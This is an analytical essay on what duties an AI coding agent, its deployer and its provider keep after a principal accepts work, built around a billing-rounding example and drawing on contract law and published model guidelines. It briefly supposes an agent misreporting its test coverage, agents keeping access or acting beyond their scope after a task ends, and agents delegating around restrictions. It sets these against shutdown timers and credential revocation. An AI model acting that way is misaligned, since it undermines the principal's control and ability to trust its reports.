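# An AI agent's responsibility for delivered work after the principal signs off

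## What sign-off is and which duties could outlast it

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as editing code, sending messages and changing records. When an agent finishes a task, the person or organisation it worked for can accept the result, and most people then treat the work as done. But some defects only show up afterwards, and it is not settled whether anyone still has any duty at that point or, if so, who does.

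Suppose a company bills its customers for usage, at prices that include fractions of a cent, and asks a coding agent to rewrite the rounding code in its billing service. The old code added up a customer's charges and rounded the total. The new code rounds each charge before adding. Every test passes because every test uses an invoice with a single charge, where the two methods agree. An engineer merges the change into the code the company runs and closes the task. Three weeks later, the month-end run produces invoices with many charges, and some are a few cents out. For example, a customer with six charges of $1.006 should owe $6.04 but is billed $6.06. The company has already sent the invoices when somebody notices.

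Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) observe in *Who Finishes the Job?* that people usually consider an agent's change finished once it is merged, though a small share of such changes need a fix within a month.

### The parties and the merge

The agent here is the coding system that rewrote the rounding. In *Own the Outer Loop*, a conference talk on engineering with agents, Osmani (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, meaning the files, tools, memory and permissions around the model. The harness affects what the agent can do after the merge, since the same model cannot check invoices without permission to read them.

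The principal is the party the agent works for and the one that can accept or reject the result. Here, that is the billing company, acting through its engineer. The deployer runs the agent and gives it tools and access. It may be the billing company itself or an outside firm that rents the agent out. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses a system, which for coding tools means the customer. The provider sells the tool and writes its terms of use, and can be yet another company.

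Sign-off, or acceptance, is the principal's act of taking the work as done, which in the example is the merge. Handoff is the moment when control of the work passes from the agent to the principal. A merge often does both at once, but they can happen separately. If the agent keeps permission to alter the live billing code after the merge, the company has accepted the work without yet having sole control of it. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the rules by which US federal agencies buy goods and services, also treats acceptance and delivery as separate events. Acceptance may come before, at or after delivery, and ownership normally passes at formal acceptance, wherever the goods are.

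Those rules define acceptance as the act of an authorised representative acknowledging that the work conforms to the contract. Both parts of this definition are hard to apply to agent work. On authority, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Duma and colleagues (2026) that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting a merge) carry no record of human review. A principal can also sign off on work before it exists. Farrag and Saber found one vendor whose documentation describes a product that evaluates a change and records its own approval if the change falls below a risk threshold that a person set once.

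The acknowledgement is even less certain. An approval is evidence that somebody with authority approved the work, but not of what they understood. Farrag and Saber read 121 documents covering four coding tools, the controls of the platforms they run on, and the terms of seven providers. The terms make users responsible for checking output, but the pair found no record in these documents of whether a user had done so. This finding calls for caution because it is a claim of absence in a preprint, and readers who re-tested eight such claims refuted five, though this one still stands in the revised version. It also fits what users report. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, one participant "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", accepted the code and ran the tests, much as the billing engineer did.

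A latent defect is a fault present at sign-off that a reasonable inspection would not have found, and any other fault present at sign-off is a patent defect. The rounding error was in the code on the day of the merge, so it did not arise later, but whether it was latent is open to argument. US contract rulings have treated a defect as patent where the buyer could have found it "without undue effort", according to the law firm Cohen Seglias, and a defect the buyer knew about cannot be latent. If the engineer could have entered a six-charge invoice and compared totals in a minute, the error looks patent. The argument for calling it latent is much stronger if only the month-end run generates such invoices and nobody had a sample available.

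The example also has a clear end, because the company asked for one change and closed the task. If the company had told the agent to keep the billing code working from then on, the agent would have had a standing mandate, which is authority to keep doing a kind of work over a period. Each merge would then have completed one change without ending the job.

### Four duties

Four different duties might survive the merge.

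| Duty | What sets it off | What it requires in the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sign-off itself | Somebody keeps checking invoices for faults, usually for a fixed watch period |
| Reporting | Knowledge of a fault | Whoever learns that totals are wrong tells the company, but need not go looking |
| Rollback or repair | A known fault, plus authority to act | The old rounding code comes back, or a corrected version replaces it; customers get credits, because nobody can unsend an invoice |
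| Warranty | A promise made in advance, and a defect within the stated period | The party that made the promise fixes the code or pays for the loss |

Any one of these duties can hold without the others. Auditors, for example, have a duty to report but not to monitor. *AS 2905*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets out what an auditor should do on learning, after signing a report, of facts that might have changed it. An older PCAOB text of the rule, as amended in 2002, states that the auditor need not make any continuing inquiry once the report is out, but must find out as soon as practicable whether any such new information is reliable. By analogy, an agent would not have to recheck old invoices just in case, but if it came across the rounding code again during an unrelated job and noticed the mistake, it would have to tell the company.

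An agent can also have a duty to monitor without a duty to repair. A company might let an agent read invoice totals and raise an alarm but not change anything, which makes sense if a hasty fix could do more damage than a two-cent error. A duty to repair does not imply a warranty, either. The company could ask the deployer to restore the old code and pay for the work like any other job. A warranty would settle who bears that cost before anyone knows of a defect.

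US procurement treats buying a warranty as a separate decision from buying the work. The *FAR Overhaul* describes a warranty as a right to have defects corrected despite acceptance, for a stated period or amount of use. Warranties are optional, and officials are to weigh the contractor's charge for taking on the later liability. A separate clause covers the reporting of nonconforming items. The law firm Bradley (2020), in *Absent timely revocation government acceptance is conclusive*, describes a dispute over thermal sights for armoured vehicles, some of them allegedly defective. The government had declined to include a warranty, accepted the sights and did not revoke its acceptance in time, so the board that heard the dispute rejected its claim over the defects.

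### Three questions in the word "responsibility"

People who ask who is responsible for the wrong invoices may mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses of the word: causing something, having a role with tasks or duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

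Causation does little to settle who is responsible, because everyone involved is a cause. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The agent's rewrite, the merge, and the decision to test only single-charge invoices all meet that test.

What the agent should do is a question about its role. Porter and colleagues divide roles into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and argue that an AI system can hold only tasks, since it is not a legal person and, on their account, not a moral agent either. If they are right, "the agent must report the error" means that somebody gave the agent the task of reporting, and that any duty behind the task belongs to a person or an organisation. They also say that any role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the capabilities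 and support available, and free of conflict with the actor's other tasks. An instruction to monitor invoices, however well worded, is not achievable for an agent that has no access to them.

Legal liability for harm is a separate, backward-looking matter. It arises only once harm has occurred, and only people and institutions can bear it. In negligence, the most common route to liability in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, reproduces the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which separates questions of duty and liability. One is whose duty it was, or is, to do something about this, and another is who is, or will be, liable for it.

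The party that has to pay need not be the one that acted badly. *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. Contracts can also shift who pays. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make the user responsible for the correctness of output, however autonomously the agent produced it. JetBrains' terms require users to cover claims against the company that relate to their outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid. A provider might therefore have to answer a claim in court while its customer pays for the outcome.

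The answers can therefore differ in a single case. If the agent reports the rounding error as soon as it finds it, the agent has done what it should. The billing company may still have to answer to its customers for the overcharge, and a warranty from the deployer may still determine who pays for the credits.

### Three positions

Most people who disagree about which duties survive sign-off hold one of three views. Much of the reasoning comes from construction law, where courts have argued for decades over whether an owner's acceptance of a building ends the contractor's responsibility. Those cases largely concern injured third parties, who are most like the customers with wrong invoices here, so they apply less directly to what a deployer owes the company that merged the change.

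Full release is the view that acceptance ends all of the agent's duties, and the best reason for it is control. ConstructionRisk, a site on construction law, reports a ruling in which the court explained that a contractor has no authority to inspect or change the property after completing the work, and may not even be allowed onto it, while the owner was free to refuse the work or to accept it on condition of repairs. An agent whose access ends with the task is in the same position, and only the company sees its own month-end data. Some engineers reach a similar conclusion from professional ethics. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses the views of four practitioners, who all hold that responsibility for outcomes stays with the human. Osmani says that agents "cannot inherit the consequences".

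Continuing answerability bases the obligation on having made the thing. The maker introduced the fault and was best placed to avoid it, and approval from somebody who could not properly judge the work does not make it safer. The people harmed by the fault may never have accepted anything. In an opinion by Judge Chambers, a US state court called the old rule protecting contractors after acceptance "outmoded, incorrect, and harmful" and joined 37 states that had dropped it. In a road-works case described by JD Supra (2013), Colorado's Court of Appeals similarly found that a contractor may owe care for a foreseeable danger even after the city has accepted the work and the crew has left. A concern about fairness also supports this view. Porter and colleagues warn that the human nearest to a failure tends to absorb the blame, and in the billing case that human is the engineer who pressed merge.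 If an AI system can hold only tasks, the "maker" of an agent's work would have to be the deployer or the provider.

Under partial release, the effect of sign-off depends on what the principal knew or could have found out. Acceptance is a judgement, and it seems fair to hold people to a judgement only as far as they were able to make it. A California court, quoted by ConstructionRisk, said that acceptance shifts liability to the owner, provided that a reasonable inspection would have disclosed the defect. Some duties can also outlast others under this view. The duty to monitor might end at the merge, since the company can watch its own invoices, while the duty to report continues because the agent or its deployer may learn something that the company does not know. If a one-minute test with a six-charge invoice would have exposed the rounding error, the company would have to pay for the credits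 itself, but a deployer that already knew about the error would still have to tell the company.

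## What a principal's acceptance releases and what it leaves owed

The case for partial release depends on how accepting work affects a promise. Suppose the deployer of the coding agent promised the billing company correct rounding code. If the code is correct, the deployer has kept the promise and the merge only confirms it. If the code is wrong, the deployer still owes a correct version after the merge, unless the company gave up its claim to one by merging.

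### Acceptance as release from a promise

A common view in philosophy is that the person who receives a promise (the promisee) can cancel it. *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations* (Sakharova, 2024) quotes several writers who hold this view. H.L.A. Hart wrote that the promisee has "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in that one matter. Joseph Raz says she can release the promisor whenever she likes, and David Owens adds that only she can. On this view, the billing company can decide that a few cents do not matter and tell the deployer to leave the code as it is.

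Merging the code is not the same as forgiving the errors in it. Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), describes powers like the power to release someone from a duty as abilities to change rights and duties "by acts intended to achieve these changes". The engineer who merged the code intended to put it into use. If the engineer thought the totals were right, they cannot have intended to forgive a rounding error. Consent has similar limits. A homeowner who invites a guest to dinner permits the guest to come in, but not to go through the homeowner's letters.

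What acceptance releases depends largely on what the principal knew. A principal who knows about a fault and takes the work anyway, without asking for a repair, has usually released that fault. The case is less clear when the principal knows only that there may be faults. Suppose the engineer did not know about the rounding error but noticed that every test used an invoice with a single charge, and merged anyway. The engineer knowingly took a chance, so it seems fair to treat the company as having accepted whatever a check of that gap would have found. That would be much less fair if the agent had reported that its tests covered typical invoices, because the engineer would then have been relying on the report rather than knowingly taking a chance.

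People can also release claims they don't know about, as buyers do when they take a used car "as is". But they say so explicitly, often in return for a lower price. A merge includes no such statement, so a release of claims for unknown faults would have to come from the contract for the work.

Sakharova rejects the common view, at least for contracts. She compares two kinds of permission. A landowner who allows someone onto her land immediately ends that person's duty to stay out, whatever the visitor does next. But suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver on 1 April, and the buyer says 2 April would also be fine. If the supplier relies on this and delivers on 2 April, the buyer cannot hold the supplier liable for the delay. If the supplier still delivers on 1 April, the buyer has to take the delivery, because the supplier is performing a duty under the contract. That duty survived even though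 the buyer gave up the power to enforce it, and on her account of English law, only a new agreement between the two sides could end it.

If she is right, a company that tells the deployer not to bother about the rounding may lose its claim over the error while the deployer still has a duty to correct it. Her argument is about contract law and does not settle the morality of promising. Some lawyers would deny that an unenforceable duty is a legal duty. Still, a deployer that no longer has to pay for a fault in signed-off work cannot conclude from this alone that it has no duty to mention the fault.

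The company can give up only its own claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts promises, which the promisor owes only to the people who received them, with the duty not to harm, which people owe to everybody. The customers in the billing example received no promise from the deployer and accepted nothing. An overcharged customer has a claim against the billing company for the two cents under their own contract, and the company cannot cancel that claim by merging code or forgiving the deployer. A customer's claim against the deployer would be harder to establish, because it would have to rest on careless work rather than a promise, but the merge does not cancel it either.

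Riedl and Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists have paid too little attention to third parties. The standard model in computer science covers an agent and the programmer or user it serves. The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, also covers the outsiders an agent does business with. The billing customers are a step further away, since they never dealt with the agent and probably don't know it exists.

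### What a buyer keeps after accepting goods

Contract law has detailed rules on what acceptance releases and what it leaves owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* quotes a standard US definition of a contract as a promise or set of promises that the law enforces. The most developed rules on acceptance cover the sale of goods.

In the US, the rules on accepting goods are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Section 2-606 lists three ways a buyer can accept. The first is to tell the seller that the goods are as agreed, or that the buyer will keep them despite a fault. The second is to fail to reject them. Both count only after the buyer has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods. The third is to treat the goods as their own, and the section attaches no inspection condition to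 this. Putting code into a live billing service seems to fit that description well.

Under section 2-607, a buyer who accepts goods must pay the price, can no longer reject them, and has to prove any breach. But the buyer can still claim damages for a fault, sometimes even one they knew about when they accepted. The main condition is that they tell the seller within a reasonable time after they discovered the breach or should have discovered it. A buyer who fails to do so loses every remedy.

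Section 2-608 allows some buyers to go further and revoke their acceptance, which puts them in the same position as if they had rejected the goods. The fault must substantially reduce the value of the goods to that buyer. A buyer who did not know about the fault must have accepted because it was hard to discover or because the seller gave assurances. A buyer who did know can revoke only if they reasonably expected a repair that never came. In either case, the buyer must revoke within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for a reason other than the fault.

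Under these rules, the billing company could probably claim damages if it told the deployer soon after the month-end run. It is less clear that the company could revoke its acceptance. An error of two cents on one invoice is trivial, although code that exists only to round charges, and rounds them wrongly, may be worth very little to the company. It would be harder to show that the error was difficult to discover. If a quick test would have exposed it, the company would need to point to some assurance, such as a statement by the agent that it had tested invoices with several charges. The condition about later changes could also be hard to meet, because other engineers may have built on the new code within days.

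The 1980 UN convention on international sales of goods puts more pressure on the buyer to inspect. Article 38 requires the buyer to examine the goods within as short a period as is practicable in the circumstances. Under article 39, a buyer loses the right to rely on a fault unless they give notice describing it within a reasonable time after they discovered it or ought to have discovered it. They must also give notice within two years of actually receiving the goods, even for faults nobody could have found sooner, unless the contract contains a guarantee for a different period.

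Under Article 40, sellers cannot rely on the buyer's late inspection or late notice if they knew of the facts behind the fault, or could not have been unaware of them, and did not disclose them. If a similar rule applied to the deployer, and it had already seen its agent make the same rounding mistake for another customer without disclosing it, it could not object that the billing company took three weeks to notice.

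Neither set of rules applies neatly to an agent that edits its customer's own code. Article 2 covers goods, and the UN convention excludes contracts in which services make up most of what the seller must provide. A service provider often promises less than a seller does. According to a UK law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, UK law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into contracts for AI agents. A supplier can meet that duty by developing the agent carefully, even if some of its output is wrong. In that case, the wrong invoices would not by themselves prove that the deployer broke any promise, and there would have been little liability for the company's merge to release. The sales rules are more useful here as a guide to what lawmakers have thought fair than as a prediction of what a court would decide.

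### Building work and the people who never accepted it

Building contracts are closer to agent work in one respect, because the contractor changes something the owner already has and will go on using. Many set a defects period. Under the standard general conditions of the American Institute of Architects, if work is found not to meet the contract within a year of substantial completion, the contractor must correct it once the owner gives notice, unless the owner had already accepted that particular condition in writing. The owner therefore releases a fault by accepting it knowingly and specifically, but moving into the building does not release unknown faults. After the year ends, the contractor no longer has to come back and do repairs under this provision, but the owner may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

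In US federal contracts, the standard inspection clause for supplies makes acceptance conclusive, except in cases of latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. This rule explains how the government could lose the dispute over thermal sights for armoured vehicles.

All of these rules concern the party that accepted the work. For injured outsiders, US courts long applied the accepted-work doctrine. Once an owner had accepted a contractor's work, the contractor was no longer liable to third parties whom the work injured, even if the contractor had been careless. Courts reasoned mainly that a contractor owed a duty of care only to the other party to the contract, and that an owner who took over defective work became the real cause of any later accident. Many courts made exceptions, for instance where the contractor knew of a hidden danger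 or the work was dangerous by nature.

The first reason became much weaker after *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which New York's highest court allowed a driver to sue a car maker that he had no contract with. Courts took much longer to apply the same reasoning to builders. In *Peters v. Forster* (2004), Indiana's Supreme Court dropped the accepted-work doctrine and held that a contractor can be liable after acceptance if it was reasonably foreseeable that careless work would injure somebody.

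In *Davis v. Baugh* (2007), Judge Chambers wrote the Washington Supreme Court's opinion rejecting the doctrine that an owner's acceptance of the work protects the contractor from being sued. A worker had died while investigating a leak in an underground pipe that a contractor had installed at his employer's plant some years earlier. The court gave two reasons that bear directly on agents. First, owners hire contractors for their expertise, and an owner without that expertise often cannot recognise bad work. Second, contractors have less reason to be careful if acceptance protects them from being sued for carelessness.

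These cases offer the billing customers limited help because they involve death and injury, and US courts are generally much more reluctant to allow negligence claims for lost money alone. A customer overcharged by two cents would do better to ask the billing company for a credit. The reasoning in these cases would matter far more if, for example, an agent had changed an infusion pump's software and a patient was harmed.

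Acceptance mostly settles the accepting party's claims over visible faults and leaves open those over hidden or concealed ones, though the rules vary. A federal agency that accepts a visible fault may have no claim left, whereas an ordinary US buyer of goods can keep a damages claim by giving prompt notice. Acceptance never protects a seller who committed fraud. In states that have dropped the accepted-work doctrine, an owner's acceptance no longer defeats an injured third party's claim against the contractor, though some courts, including one in California, still protect the contractor if the fault was visible.

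### Could the principal have inspected?

Treating acceptance as a release makes most sense if the principal had a real chance to inspect the work. An agent's principal can usually see more of the work than a house buyer, who can't see the pipes behind the walls. Every line of the rounding change was on the engineer's screen, and the engineer probably had the expertise to judge it, unlike many of the owners that the court in *Davis v. Baugh* had in mind. Principals more often lack time, because agents can produce code much faster than people can read it.

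*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found that 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or a machine. Only automated reviewers commented on about another 23%, so just 16% show any human participation. Even this can mean very little, since the study counted a comment as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

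These figures do not prove that 84% of changes went in unread. As Duma and colleagues point out, a reviewer who carefully reads and approves a change without commenting leaves no trace in this data. They also don't say that they limited the sample to merged changes, so it may include many proposals that nobody accepted. More importantly, agents may not be the reason for the missing reviews. When the researchers compared pull requests in the same repositories, 69.9% of the agents' and 69.2% of the humans' had no recorded human participation, so light review was evidently normal for human work too.

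The kind of attention did differ. Among the reviewed pull requests in those shared repositories, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agent work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human work. Someone who gives such an instruction has looked at part of the change but has not necessarily judged all of it. But people who engage seem to put in slightly more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

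A recorded approval can also mislead. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents acted through employees' accounts in a private repository whose review step served as evidence of compliance. In a setup like this, an employee's name on an action is weak evidence that the employee took it. A deployer relying on its customer's informed acceptance would need better evidence than an account name.

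The clearest example of the time problem comes from Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. With one engineer supervising, up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude model at a time did the work in 11 days, and the change he merged on 14 May added just over a million lines. To review all of it in those 11 days, he would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night.

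Sumner asks, "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" His answer was to check the process. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million assertions (individual checks of behaviour), written in a language independent of the one he was replacing, and he merged only once all of it passed on every platform. At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code side by side with the original.

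This process caught some serious bugs before the merge, including one that would have released the same memory twice. It missed others, and Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke because of it), all of which the team has fixed. One of them involved a check that Zig runs in every version of a program but Rust leaves out of the version meant for users. The check also did work the program needed, so leaving it out broke part of Bun's development server for users, while the developers' test versions ran normally. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so an engineer who read every line might well have missed the bug, which makes it a good candidate for a latent defect.

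Bun is close to a best case for this way of accepting work, because Sumner knew the code better than almost anyone and had an unusually thorough test suite. The billing company's tests covered only invoices with one charge. Sumner also has an interest in the account he gives, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

If a principal can easily have another agent inspect the work, a reasonable inspection may come to include doing so, and faults that used to count as latent would become faults the principal should have found. So far, the evidence for relying on AI reviewers is mixed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) looked at 3,109 pull requests and found that 45% of those with only automated review were merged, compared with 68% of those with only human review. In a set of 98 unmerged pull requests with only automated review, 60% were in the lowest band for feedback quality,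 meaning that at most 30% of the feedback was useful. Merge rates do not show how many faults a reviewer catches, and the harder pull requests may have gone to people. But if most of the warnings are noise, a principal who overlooks an important one has not obviously been careless.

### The reply that the principal chose the risk

Someone who favours full release can answer that none of this matters, because nobody forced the principal to merge. The engineer could have asked for a smaller change or spent an hour on tests. Companies use agents largely to save that kind of time, and doing so often makes sense. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could verify that a fix followed within 30 days for only 4.5% of merged agent changes. A principal who skips the inspection benefits when the code turns out to be fine, so it seems only fair that they bear the loss when it does not.

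The law supports this up to a point. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer who refuses to examine goods before the contract gets no implied warranty against faults that an examination ought to have revealed. But under the official comment on that section, the seller must have demanded that the buyer examine the goods, and making them available for inspection is not enough. Suppliers of AI agents make something like this demand when their terms leave the checking to the customer.

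Requiring the customer to check the agent's work is only reasonable if the customer can do it. According to the law firm's article on Mondaq, such terms may hold up where an agent regularly hands work back to a person. It is unclear how courts would treat them once agents work without those checkpoints, partly because judges are reluctant to read a contract as leaving one side's main obligation empty. A deployer that sells its agent as not needing step-by-step checks would be in a weak position if it later relied on a clause requiring them.

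The reply works well against the billing company if the missing test was obvious, because the company then saved time by skipping it. The reply also applies to Sumner, who knew he had not read the whole port and decided, on good evidence, to merge it anyway. But he accepted it in stages. He writes that when he merged it, he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it, and the team then ran 11 rounds of security review. A principal who merges on those terms accepts the risk of further faults in the code but does not declare the work finished.

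The reply is much weaker against a deployer that knew about the fault. A principal who decides not to inspect accepts the risk of faults that neither side knows about, but does not agree that the deployer may stay silent about faults it does know about. This is why the UN convention does not let a seller who kept quiet about a known defect rely on the buyer's failure to inspect.

A principal also cannot accept a risk on other people's behalf. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version of Bun since a release of 17 June. Willison (2026) found traces of the new code in his own copy of the program and took them as evidence that it was running on millions of devices. Most users of those devices had no say in whether to merge it. If a fault in the port harmed one of them, Sumner's decision to merge would not release that person's claim, which would depend on their agreement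 with Anthropic and on the law of negligence or product liability.

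## Who could hold a duty once the agent's session has ended

A duty that continues after the merge needs somebody to carry it out. When the billing company finds the wrong invoices three weeks later, the engineer probably still works there and the deployer is probably still in business. But the agent session that rewrote the rounding code has most likely ended, and much of the information it had may be gone.

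### What is left of the agent

A coding agent works in sessions. During a session, the model can draw on its context, which is text such as the engineer's request, the files it has opened, its test results and its own reasoning. Unless the product or the deployer saves that context, it disappears when the session closes, and the same model starts its next job with no memory of the billing code.

A saved conversation can still be incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, favouring the newest messages, and that users may not know which parts the model can still access. Some OpenAI models also reason in text that neither the user nor the developer sees, except perhaps as a summary. If the agent gave its reason for thinking single-charge tests were enough only in that text,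 the engineer may never be able to read that reason.

Even the model may lose access to its earlier reasoning. According to the developer guide *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's programming interface now drops saved reasoning after certain changes of model, or when the end user or organisation changes. Answers can then get worse, and the model may repeat earlier work. So if an outside deployer ran the rewrite and the billing company continued the same conversation under its own account, the model would probably lose its earlier reasoning.

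The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and that existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Anyone who returned to an old conversation to ask why GPT-5.1 had made a particular choice would have got an answer from a newer model instead.

Finally, a careful company cancels an agent's credentials (the keys that give it access to other systems) once the job is over. After that, even an agent whose session was perfectly restored could explain the rounding code but not change it.

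Some agents keep running after they finish a job. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, which carry out ongoing tasks for their users. An agent like this could still be running at month-end, but it would find the rounding error only if somebody had given it access to the invoices and a reason to look at them.

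### Five possible holders

If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can hold tasks but not moral or legal duties, we need to ask whether each candidate could do the work, and also whether it could owe the duty or would only be the means by which somebody else meets it.

The original session has the best record of how the change was made, possibly including the moment when the agent read the test file and saw that every invoice had one charge. But the agent can't act in a closed session, so it must finish any task assigned to that session before the handoff. Keeping the session open for three weeks would be of limited help, because the agent would see the results of the month-end run only if somebody sent them.

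A later session can work from the code, the saved conversation and any notes. In the billing case, these might be enough, because the version history contains both the old and new rounding code, and a fresh session that compared them could find the mistake about as easily as the original session could have. Saved notes matter more for facts that were never in the code. If the engineer had told the agent during the job that customers only ever have one charge, a later session without a record of that message would see that the code was wrong but not why anyone had thought it was right. A person or a scheduled program also has to start the later session.

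The product here is the coding tool that many customers use. It can't owe anything, so any duty would belong to its provider. The provider may see the same rounding mistake at several companies and be able to correct the tool for all of them, but that wouldn't repair code the billing company has already merged. The provider may also never see that company's invoices, and may not keep its code.

A deployer can make promises, keep logs, pay for repairs and be sued. An outside deployer can also start a new session and give it the old notes, so it could plausibly hold a duty to report or repair. But it usually lacks access to the customer's systems once the job is over. If the billing company runs the agent itself, the deployer and the principal are the same party, and the provider is the only outside party that could hold a duty.

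The engineer who approved the merge can see the month-end invoices, can get permission to restore the old code, and knows whom to tell about the overcharges, but may know very little about how the agent tested its work. People also change jobs, so a company that wants the billing code looked after for years should give that role to a team rather than to the engineer who approved the merge.

### Permission to act after the task

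Whoever repairs the rounding code needs permission to change it, and an agent's permission normally ends with the task. OpenAI added a detailed rule on this to its Model Spec in September 2025, and the release notes compare the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI requires the model and the user to share a "scope of autonomy". The scope settles which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using data), and when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI recommends recording it in a form that software can check. Its example of such a record has five fields:

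- the tools the model may use
- the latest time at which it may act
- the most it may spend
- any limits on how it uses the tools
- further details in free text

Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the time is up, the model stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. Before then, it may not go outside the scope even if that appears to be in the user's interest, though it can explain the problem and ask for approval. If it passes work to other agents, it must make sure they keep to the same scope and obey any later order to stop. This was a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models could override it.

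OpenAI illustrates the rule with a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing all reservations. If the hotel cancelled the room a week later, the model would therefore need a new scope before it could book another, even if the traveller clearly still needed a room.

The same thing would happen in the billing case if the engineer had allowed edits to the billing service only until the end of that day. A later session that came across the faulty code while working on something else for the company could tell the engineer and offer to fix it, but could not restore the old code on its own. That seems right because other code may by then depend on the new rounding, and an agent with a different job is unlikely to have checked.

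OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new version keeps the London example, with the same budget and 24-hour limit, and that the model still may not exceed either for the user's benefit.

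*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, compares the two versions and identifies several changes that affect work after a task. Models should now actively support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should keep their actions easy to follow. They should not bypass a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. In the 2025 version, that principle included advice to document actions and explain how to reverse them before doing anything irreversible. If the advice moved with the principle, users can now tell the model to skip it.

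The Model Spec describes how OpenAI aims for its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully live up to the new version. A deployer that needs an agent to stop at a certain time should therefore also cancel its credentials at that time.

The law on human agents is more flexible than OpenAI's timer, which runs out regardless of the model's conclusions. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, an agent's actual authority ends at the point the two sides agreed, or when a reasonable agent would conclude from the circumstances that the principal no longer wants it to act. For an AI agent, the rule would apply to the deployer. If an outside deployer's contract covered one change to the billing code, the deployer should conclude that it may not make another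 once the company has merged the first.

Outsiders may not know that the agent's authority has ended. The Restatement also covers apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party reasonably believes the agent still acts for the principal. If the deployer's agent kept access to the billing company's email and promised credits to customers after the job was over, the company might have to honour those promises. This is a good reason to close an agent's accounts promptly, even if everyone expects it to behave well.

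Duties can outlast authority, however. A human agent must generally keep the principal's confidential information private after the relationship ends. That duty survives easily because the agent doesn't need permission to fulfill it. A deployer could also still owe a repair to the billing code, but it could make the repair only if the company let it back into the company's systems. If the company refused, it would be hard to blame the deployer for the delay.

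Anthropic's constitution, its equivalent of the Model Spec, instead addresses the case in which its model, Claude, notices that a process is still running and no human is aware of it. Claude may then bring the work to an orderly close, or at least seek a person's attention before continuing. This guidance depends on whether people know about the process, so it can apply before any deadline has passed. If the engineer asked an agent to watch invoice totals and then moved to another team without telling anybody, OpenAI's rule would stop the agent at the set time, while Anthropic's guidance would have it look for a person sooner.

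Both companies' approaches allow duties after the merge. The billing company could approve a second scope on the day it merged the code, with read-only access to invoice totals, permission to message the billing team, and an end date two days after the month-end run. A new session could then do that work. Neither approach allows an agent to stay active on its own initiative, whether because it still feels responsible for the result or for any other reason.

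### How software marks a task as finished

Some software that connects agents also treats the end of a task as final. One example is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. The billing company might use it if its own assistant passed the rounding job to an outside deployer's coding agent. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, nobody can restart a task once it has been completed, cancelled or rejected, or has failed. To get a correction, the client starts a new exchange, which can carry the old task's context identifier and cite that task by its ID.

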